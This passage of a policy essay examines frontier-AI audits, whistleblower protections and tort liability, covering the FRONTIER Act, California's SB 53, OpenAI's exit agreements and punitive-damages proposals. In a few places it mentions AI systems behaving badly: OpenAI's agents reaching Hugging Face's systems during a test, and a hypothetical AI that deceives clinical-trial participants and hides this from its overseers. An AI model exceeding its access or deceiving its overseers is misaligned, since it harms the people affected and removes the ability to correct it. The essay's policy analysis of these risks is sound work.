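On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers in Washington that the company supported the FRONTIER Act's proposal for independent audits. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal bill requiring third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. He endorsed only parts of the bill.

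Six days earlier, Lehane (2026) had published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, an essay that suggests where OpenAI and the bill's sponsors might disagree. He asked for national rules based on models' capabilities, whereas the FRONTIER Act uses compute, revenue and spending to decide who is covered. He also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not propose letting the commerce secretary suspend a model. He did not reject either provision.

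Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He did not say that auditors had become more competent. On his account, the company changed its mind because the risks had grown. This fits the consent explanation, that OpenAI could have supported audits earlier but did not want to, better than the readiness one.

The endorsement is still only modest evidence of what OpenAI would accept in practice. As with Sam Altman's call for licensing in 2023, supporting a bill before Congress commits a company to little until the bill becomes law. The Illinois audits will also measure developers against frameworks they write themselves. OpenAI's continued support for adequacy assessments would be better evidence of consent if Congress gave IVOs enough power to force expensive changes.

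Other parts of the industry remain opposed. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, urged California to reject SB 813 two weeks before OpenAI endorsed it. The group called the bill premature because methods of auditing AI were still developing and legislators had not decided which uses needed outside review. It preferred international standards, along with risk management programmes and impact assessments that companies carry out themselves.

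The argument about immaturity has some merit. SB 813 does not require an IVO to have a record of successful assessments or independently validated methods. But it also does not require any company to hire one. The market may develop very slowly if governments cannot create a system to approve auditors until auditors have experience, and auditors cannot find enough clients until that system exists.

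### Shortages, capture and false assurance

The shortage of auditors is easier to solve for audits of compliance than for audits of adequacy. Accounting and security firms already know how to compare a company's conduct with its written procedures, although they would need help from AI specialists. Few organizations can judge whether a safeguard against a biological weapon would work. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract such work to experts, but the IVO would remain responsible for the result. Congress's audit agency would also report every year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

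Only a handful of developers are likely to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier, so an IVO might depend on one of them for much of its income, and losing that client could put it out of business. King expects IVOs to compete on rigour because developers will not want to hire one with a reputation for incompetence. But developers may also prefer one that is cheap, quick and easy to satisfy.

An IVO would still have a good reason to report weaknesses, because it could lose its licence for missing them. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy that the developer ignored. But the penalty would come only after somebody discovered the mistake. For a rare catastrophe, that could take many years or happen too late.

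Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs to assess models carefully. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The likely defence is that a small organization could not insure itself against a disaster costing billions of dollars, so hardly anyone would apply for a licence without protection. But the immunity would leave the quality of assessments heavily dependent on the Commerce Department.

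The department would face its own risk of capture because it would need people who understand frontier models, many of whom have worked for the companies that build them. IVOs would recruit from the same group. King sees former AI company engineers as a source of talent, and they may well be best able to spot a weak safeguard, but they may also have friends at their former company, own its shares or hope to return. The bill requires IVOs to demonstrate independence from the industry and report their funding, but leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the department.

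Even an honest audit can give false assurance if the public misunderstands what it covered. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank's accounts a clean opinion 14 days before the bank failed in March 2023. The opinion addressed whether the accounts were fairly presented, but many people would have taken it to mean that the bank was safe.

Technology companies have had similar problems. Under a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to hire outside assessors to review its privacy programme every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers found the programme effective for the period from February 2015 to February 2017. During that time, the company learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent.

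An AI developer could likewise advertise a successful compliance audit as proof that its models are safe. Clear reporting would reduce this danger. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to describe the scope of its assessment, the methods it used and any limits on its access. Compliance auditors would have to disclose their methods and the information they reviewed, but would not have to warn readers that they had not judged whether the framework was good enough.

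## Whistleblower protections

An auditor works mainly from records the company provides. Employees may know about a problem that never reached those records, such as a test that managers decided to skip. Whistleblower laws let people report some problems without losing their jobs, but they mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve nothing illegal.

### Dangers that break no law

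The United States has no general whistleblower law for employees of private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Federal protections for private employees usually cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws apply only to reports of legal violations, though New York's is an exception.

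During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body, because OpenAI might not yet have done anything illegal.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's general whistleblower law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe their employer broke the law and who report it to a government agency or someone with authority over them. It does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them for red-teaming and safety evaluations.

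### A skipped safety test

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California learns that managers released a model without testing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The company states in its published safety framework that it runs this test before every release.

In 2024 no law required the company to follow its own framework. If the engineer had reported the skipped test to the state attorney general and the company had fired her for it, the general whistleblower law would probably not have protected her. She could have argued that the company had misled its customers or investors, but she would have had to identify that violation before she knew whether she could safely report the test.

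SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so skipping a test their framework requires is now a violation that any employee can report. An employee could also report a published statement that falsely claimed the company had run the test. LawAI notes that employees had never before had protection for correcting their companies' safety statements in this way.

Her position gets weaker if the facts change slightly:

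- **The framework never promised the test.** Skipping it may then be legal. SB 53 still protects reports of a danger, but only from a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- **She works on the product's design.** She is probably not a covered employee. LawAI thinks a court could read the term broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of the safety team.
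- **She is a contractor.** She has no protection under SB 53 unless a court decides that she is really an employee.
- **The company earns less than $500 million a year.** It has no duty to publish or follow a framework, so she would have to be a covered employee reporting a danger.

A covered employee must also reasonably believe that the danger is specific and substantial and comes from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for such a risk is the same as in the FRONTIER Act, at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who knows only that nobody ran a test will struggle to estimate how many people the model might kill. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, while New York's general law covers a serious danger to even one person.

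The whistleblower protections in early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The newspaper reported that the bill's sponsor could not recall key details of the last-minute changes, so his account does not show who wanted the narrower version.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

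The 2023 papers by Anderljung and colleagues and by Bengio and colleagues mentioned whistleblowers only briefly. The subject became prominent on 17 May 2024, when the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week of the report, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

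On 4 June, two weeks after the Seoul commitments, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them did not give their names. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

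- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have earned;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization;
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

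That July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They said the company's agreements required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, according to the National Law Review. They also said employees had to give up the rewards that Congress offers for reporting securities violations. These whistleblowers could go to the SEC because securities law already restricts such clauses, but an employee worried about a dangerous model would often have had no agency to complain to.

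### Whether timing explains the omission

The White House pledge and the British paper both appeared before the public knew about OpenAI's exit agreements. The Vox report came out four days before the Seoul announcement, when negotiators had probably finished most of the text. The simplest explanation for the omission may be that hardly anyone was asking for whistleblower protections.

This explanation fits the evidence better than three of the four main ones. The promises requested in the letter needed neither a new law nor better test methods, and there is no record of an official rejecting the idea on its merits in 2023 or 2024.

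The consent explanation is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI was still using these agreements when it joined the White House pledge, and a promise not to silence critics would have forced it to change them. But nobody is known to have proposed such a promise, and OpenAI dropped the clauses within days of their becoming public. If officials had known about the agreements, they might have obtained the same concession earlier.

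Timing only partly excuses the drafters. Both research papers had mentioned whistleblowers months before Seoul, and all three texts already addressed employees as a possible security threat. The drafters could also have considered whether companies might retaliate against whistleblowers.

### What a company can promise and what needs a law

A company can voluntarily promise not to retaliate, to remove gag clauses from its contracts and to provide an anonymous reporting channel. It can also put these promises in employment contracts, which staff could enforce in court.

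In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation and offers staff an anonymous hotline. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised employees a way to report breaches of that policy anonymously, and said that non-disparagement agreements would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reviewed seven developers in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, noting that it did so only after the press exposed its exit agreements. Until a company publishes its policy, job applicants cannot compare the policy with a rival's, and outsiders cannot check whether the policy has an exception for confidential information.

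The safety chapter of the EU code of practice also lists publishing a whistleblower policy and not retaliating against whistleblowers among the signs of a healthy attitude to risk. The wording is weak, but it shows that companies could sign a text on whistleblowing once drafters included the subject.

Employees who aren't bound by gag clauses can resign and speak publicly. An Anthropic researcher did so in September 2026, and the resignation, which warned of existential risk from AI, went viral (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But people who resign lose access to new information, so regulators also need employees who can report a problem and keep their jobs.

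Whistleblowers need legal protection because a company that fires someone in breach of its own policy is unlikely to rehire them voluntarily. A court can order reinstatement and damages, and a statute can shift the burden of proof. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Under California's rules, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

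SB 53 made one of these possible commitments mandatory. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, give monthly updates to each person who uses it, and report to the board every quarter. LawAI found that employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. An employee with an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel correctly and have no claim under SB 53 if their identity leaked and the company fired them.

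### The clauses compared

| Law or bill | People covered | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | All employees for violations; certain safety staff for dangers | Violations of the act; dangers from catastrophic risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can act | Damages, court orders and legal fees; fines of up to $10,000 |
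| New York RAISE Act | No clause of its own; general state law covers employees and contractors | Under general law, violations and substantial, specific dangers | Public bodies or supervisors | Lawsuit under general law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Employees of frontier developers | Broadly as in California | Includes an anonymous internal channel | Ban on retaliation |
| EU law | Workers, contractors, shareholders and job applicants; also relatives and colleagues at risk | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, authorities and, in some cases, the public | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
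| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific dangers | Regulators, Congress, or people inside the company | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal AI law; possibly dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
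| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |

The engineer who learned of the skipped test would probably have a simpler case in Europe than elsewhere. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, so skipping an important test could itself be a breach, whatever the company's framework said. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can also cover someone who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. The American texts in the table protect reports to officials or inside the company, so SB 53 might not have helped Kokotajlo, who wanted to remain free to criticize OpenAI in public.

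Some critics think SB 53 is also weak on enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that it lacks a proper set of remedies. This is partly mistaken, because remedies in the state's existing labour code apply, and the California Legislature let employees who win a case recover their attorney's fees. The law also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, according to the text on FindLaw. But for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the $10,000 fine is only 0.002% of that revenue, so any deterrent must come mainly from lawsuits.

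Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Luskin explained in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. They could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security without having to estimate whether it might kill more than 50 people. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential.

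The Grassley bill also has gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warned that it could leave out contractors who test frontier models for companies, and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The second gap would matter to the engineer in California because her company broke a state rule. She would have to rely on SB 53, or show that the skipped test created a substantial and specific danger.

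The US House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has strong remedies for whistleblowers. An employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court for a jury trial if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. The draft provides double back pay, but that might still fall short for people like Kokotajlo, whose main loss would have been equity. They would have to recover it through compensatory damages or another remedy.

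The draft is less clear about what employees could report. It defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law related to AI, and Congress has passed few such laws. It also protects the disclosures listed in a section of federal law written for government employees, including reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The draft would be almost as broad as Grassley's bill if courts applied that list to private companies, but otherwise it would mainly protect reports about the new duties it creates. The Future of Privacy Forum described the clause as covering violations of federal AI laws, and noted that California and Illinois go further by requiring companies to tell covered employees about their rights and provide an anonymous channel.

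### The missing section of the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors left out the whistleblower clause when they turned the frontier provisions of that draft into the FRONTIER Act. The bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website has nine sections, and none mentions whistleblowers or retaliation.

The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, including employees, confidentially report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public. *Congress moves at tech pace* called it odd that the bill would create a way for employees to report incidents without protecting their jobs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the act. For example, skipping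 a test could violate a company's framework without being a critical safety incident.

In the statements that the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte published with the bill, the sponsors gave no reason for dropping the clause. They may have dropped it partly to keep the bill out of a third committee. The House sent the bill to its commerce and science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and a clause giving the Labor Department new work could have brought in another. The sponsors may also have expected Congress to deal with whistleblowers separately. Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, was one of two representatives behind the House version of Grassley's bill, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025), so he is unlikely to oppose whistleblower protections in principle.

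State law would fill part of the gap. California's general whistleblower law, which covers violations of federal law, would probably protect an employee who reported a breach of the FRONTIER Act. An employee in a state with weaker rules might have no protection.

### Trade secrets and security

Employers have good reasons to limit what staff disclose. A report about a dangerous model could help competitors by revealing how the company trained it, or help criminals by revealing how to get around its safeguards. An employee facing dismissal for poor work might also make a safety complaint to become harder to fire.

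Most of the proposed laws reduce the risk of exposing trade secrets by limiting who can receive a report. A regulator that learns a trade secret is much less of a threat to a company than a competitor that does. Federal trade secrets law also gives people immunity when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. Like ordinary whistleblower law, however, that immunity does not clearly cover reports of dangers that are legal. The Great American AI Act draft would let employees report to any member of Congress, whose office may be less able to protect technical secrets than a specialized agency. Congress could reduce that risk by creating a secure channel.

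The requirement for a reasonable belief excludes some false complaints, since an employee who invents a danger does not meet it. A company can still dismiss someone for poor work if it can prove that this was the real reason. Proving it may be expensive, especially where the burden of proof has shifted to the employer.

LawAI thinks a ban on retaliation is highly unlikely to hinder innovation significantly. It notes that Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball, who both value innovation highly, reacted favourably to whistleblower bills such as SB 53. The "Right to Warn" letter also accepts limits, agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. It differs most sharply from employers in asking companies to tolerate public disclosure of confidential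 information about risks as a last resort when that process fails.

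## Liability for harm

Holding AI developers liable for injuries their models cause would compensate victims, and the prospect of paying can make companies more careful beforehand. Part of this proposal was already law when the companies signed their pledges, because American courts have long required people and businesses to take reasonable care not to injure others.

### What an injured person must prove

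Accident claims in the United States mostly fall under tort law, which judges in each state have developed case by case. An injured person could bring three main kinds of claim against an AI developer.

| Claim | What the injured person must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused a foreseeable injury | Identifying a precaution that would have prevented the harm |
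| Product liability | The AI system is a product with a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, and the defect caused the injury | Courts have often declined to treat software as a product |
| Strict liability | The activity was abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the injury; carelessness is irrelevant | Courts rarely add activities to the list |

To show how negligence could apply, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagined a company that asks its model to write a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines. If it ruined equipment in a factory, the factory's owner would have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, such as disconnecting the test computers from the internet, and show that this precaution would have contained the worm.

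Product liability would probably help the owner less, because the company was still testing the model and had not sold it. Under strict liability, the owner would not need to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, but courts usually reserve that rule for activities like keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas.

If a criminal used the model to write the worm, the developer could blame the criminal. This defence is weaker when the misuse was foreseeable, and AI companies have warned about misuse. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, so the result could vary between states.

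Negligence law also gives limited protection against purely financial or emotional harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that victims should be able to recover for such harm when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. He also argues that if the model did something that would be a crime if a person did it, victims should be able to take their case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

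### Proposals of 2023 and early 2024

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023 would have let people sue AI companies whose models violated their privacy or civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognize. It would also have clarified that AI companies cannot claim protection under Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from most claims over what their users post. The two senators had introduced a separate bill on Section 230 in June, and Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it quickly that December.

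Bengio and colleagues proposed liability for foreseeable and preventable harm. This is close to the existing negligence standard, so it would have changed American law less than it might seem. It would mainly have settled doubts about whether courts would apply that standard to frontier developers.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault. If they also showed that the fault had probably influenced the AI system's output, a court could have presumed that the fault caused the output unless the defendant proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

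In early 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happened, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He also favoured strict liability for a class of AI harms. His summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that negligence claims would often fail because the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution, and deciding not to build the system does not count as one. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe, there may be no such precaution.

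### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is $1 billion. A developer worth $10 billion can pay at most $10 billion, so its expected payment is only $10 million. The victims, or the taxpayers who help them, would bear the other 99% of the expected loss.

Now suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $50 million on better safeguards. This would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, ten times the cost, but it would reduce the developer's expected payment by only $5 million. A company that considered only what it would have to pay in damages would not spend the money.

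| Who pays | Most they can pay | Expected payment | Saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company worth $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| The same company with $20 billion of insurance | $30 billion | $30 million | $15 million |
| Company worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |

Only the largest company in the table has a financial reason to buy the safeguards. The $20 billion figure for insurance comes from Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which estimated that no company could buy much more cover on the commercial market. Insurance alone therefore closes little of the gap for a $1 trillion disaster.

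Insurers could still improve safety by charging careless companies more, inspecting their safeguards, or refusing to cover them. Weil proposed that legislators require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer could not deploy its model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough of their own money. The requirement would work much like a licence, with the insurer making part of the decision.

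But insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in this market, thought a broad insurance requirement would do little good. He preferred requiring insurance only for catastrophes, from a specialized insurer that the developers would ideally own together. The developers would then have a reason to check one another's safety.

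Trout took the nuclear industry as a model in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps what they can owe after an accident. Trout proposed strict but capped liability for AI developers, who would be the only party that victims could sue. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but it does not limit the harm an accident can do, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

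In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil opposed applying the nuclear industry's liability cap to AI. He argued that a cap makes sense if the purpose is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. In his view, governments know how to make nuclear plants safe through regulation, but nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of an extremely capable AI system. He therefore wanted developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

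### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Punitive damages are money a court adds to ordinary compensation, usually to punish a defendant and deter others. Weil would use them to make a company pay for a catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million altogether. A jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages would total the full $2 billion, which a company worth $10 billion could pay.

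*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for one person's share:

Punitive damages = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the compensation due to this person, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system. The last part adjusts for how closely the person's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. The award is larger if the precautions that prevent this kind of injury also greatly reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and smaller if they barely affect it.

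In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion and each person's harm is 1% of the total. With an average connection to the catastrophic risk, the formula gives $20 million.

The method works less well when small accidents are rare. Suppose the deception in the trial had only a 10% chance of happening. The expected compensable harm would then be $1 million instead of $10 million, so each participant would receive $200 million under the formula, for a total of $20 billion. This is the right amount in theory, because a 10% chance of paying $20 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion. But it is twice what the company is worth, so the company could not pay it in full, which was the original problem. Weil acknowledged that the approach would fail if catastrophes were likely to come without smaller warnings.

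Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court wrote that few awards of punitive damages much more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and in Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. He thinks legislators are more likely than judges to make the changes he wants. Even with those changes, a jury would need a credible estimate of the 0.2% risk.

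### Objections to relying on lawsuits

Causation is often hard to prove. A person whose bank password is stolen may never discover that the thief used AI, let alone which company's model. Other companies may have fine-tuned the model or built it into their own products, and each can blame the others. Van der Merwe and colleagues also noted that lawsuits can take years, that most end in settlements that create no precedent, and that courts struggle with diffuse harms such as damage to elections. They concluded that tort law should supplement regulation, though it could fill the gap until regulation arrived.

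Weil replied that regulators have to estimate the same risks as juries, but earlier and with less information. Regulators are also better at spreading established safety practices than at making companies look for new ones. Under strict liability, a developer that discovered a better safeguard would save money by using it, even if no regulator had heard of it.

Insolvency is a smaller problem for the biggest developers than Weil's argument assumes. Trout found in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion judgment, while many start-ups probably could not. This surprised him, because he had treated insolvency as the industry's main problem. He came to think that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort decisions more. He doubted, for example, that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep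 $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, making companies pay more may change their behaviour less than the calculations above suggest.

Open release is a harder case for strict liability. A developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor users and often earns nothing from the people who benefit. Suppose an open model would bring $10 million to its developer and $100 million to everyone else, with an expected harm of $20 million. Releasing it would bring society a net benefit of $90 million, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose $10 million and might keep the model private. Under negligence, it could release the model without liability if it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because courts can take these wider benefits into account. Weil would instead keep strict liability and subsidize AI work that benefits the public.

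Even strict liability would not cover some effects of open release. If rivals learned from an open model and then rushed out dangerous systems of their own, courts would probably not hold the original developer responsible. LawAI makes the same point about any laboratory whose progress leads competitors to rush. Weil accepted that governments might need to regulate open models directly.

### What a signatory could have promised

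The commitments created no new right to sue because they were only pledges. Companies can, however, accept financial responsibility by contract, and several did so in 2023. In June, Adobe offered to cover its business customers' costs if someone sued them for copyright infringement over images from its Firefly model. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI made similar promises between September and November.

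These promises helped the companies sell their products by reassuring customers worried about copyright. They did nothing for a factory owner or hospital that had never bought an AI product. OpenAI's terms of use at the time also capped its liability to a user at $100 or the user's payments over the past year, whichever was greater. A White House signatory could have raised such a limit, or promised to carry a stated amount of accident insurance, without waiting for Congress.

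Liability was left out partly because companies would have struggled to insure against the worst disasters. According to Trout, ordinary business policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Companies could have insured against smaller accidents, but none promised to do so, plausibly because the commitments required their consent and they had little to gain by volunteering to compensate people outside the company. However, no public account shows that officials proposed such a promise in 2023, and they may have regarded liability as a matter for courts and legislators.

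### Liability in later laws and bills

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care not to cause or materially enable a catastrophe. If a developer failed to do so and harm followed, the state attorney general could have sought damages as well as penalties. Courts would have considered how good the developer's safety plan was, how closely the developer followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' plans. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue but left their ordinary claims intact.

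SB 53 contains no general duty of care. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU still has a revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that a product was defective and caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

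The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. The factory owner could not claim under it, because it excludes property used only for business. It also excludes free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which partly answers the objection about open release.

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under US federal law. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Companies could not use their terms of service to escape these claims. Congress has not enacted the bill.

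Other proposals would reduce liability for companies that meet a safety standard. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed that developers certified by a private body be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models. The RISE Act of 2025, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would have protected developers when professionals such as doctors used their systems, if the developers published specified technical information and had not acted recklessly.

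A liability shield could persuade companies to accept outside scrutiny. But victims could go uncompensated if a certifier made a mistake, as they could have under the immunity first proposed in SB 813. Ball's proposal limits this risk by shielding companies only when customers misuse their products, so a company whose own test went wrong would remain liable.

The duty of care in the Senate negotiators' draft could have given victims a new argument, because courts often treat violating a safety law as strong evidence of negligence. But according to Stan, the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Tort law is mostly state law, so the effect on victims would have depended on whether the override covered ordinary accident claims. The senators published no text specifying whether it did.

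Legislators could create a right to compensation for AI disasters, but the three state frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act do not. The limits of a voluntary pledge cannot explain why legislation omits this right. Companies' opposition may explain it, as may doubts about whether new rules are needed, a question on which scholars without an obvious financial stake disagree. Weil and Ramakrishnan differ mainly over whether companies that took reasonable care should pay, but both think careless companies should.

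### Lawsuits over chatbots

The first large group of cases concerns chatbots and vulnerable users, which the commitments hardly mentioned. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had used heavily. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss most of the case and let product liability claims over the app's design proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible.

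Other families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, including the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

State governments then began suing too. On 1 June 2026 Florida filed what its attorney general called the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The attorney general also wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. By November at least eight states were suing the company over ChatGPT (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI said it had built protections for children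 into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

### How a safety promise becomes evidence

Under US consumer law, a broken safety promise counts as deception only if the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. A false claim that a company tests every model for biological dangers could qualify. But a regulator would have to show that customers cared about the testing, which may be difficult if they bought the model to write emails. The people most at risk from a biological weapon may not be customers.

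A promise can also help a court decide what reasonable care means. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in this way. If most leading developers promise to red-team their models, an injured person can cite red-teaming as normal practice, even against a company that promised nothing. But a developer cannot escape liability just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In a well-known 1932 case, for example, a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio, although most tugboats had none.

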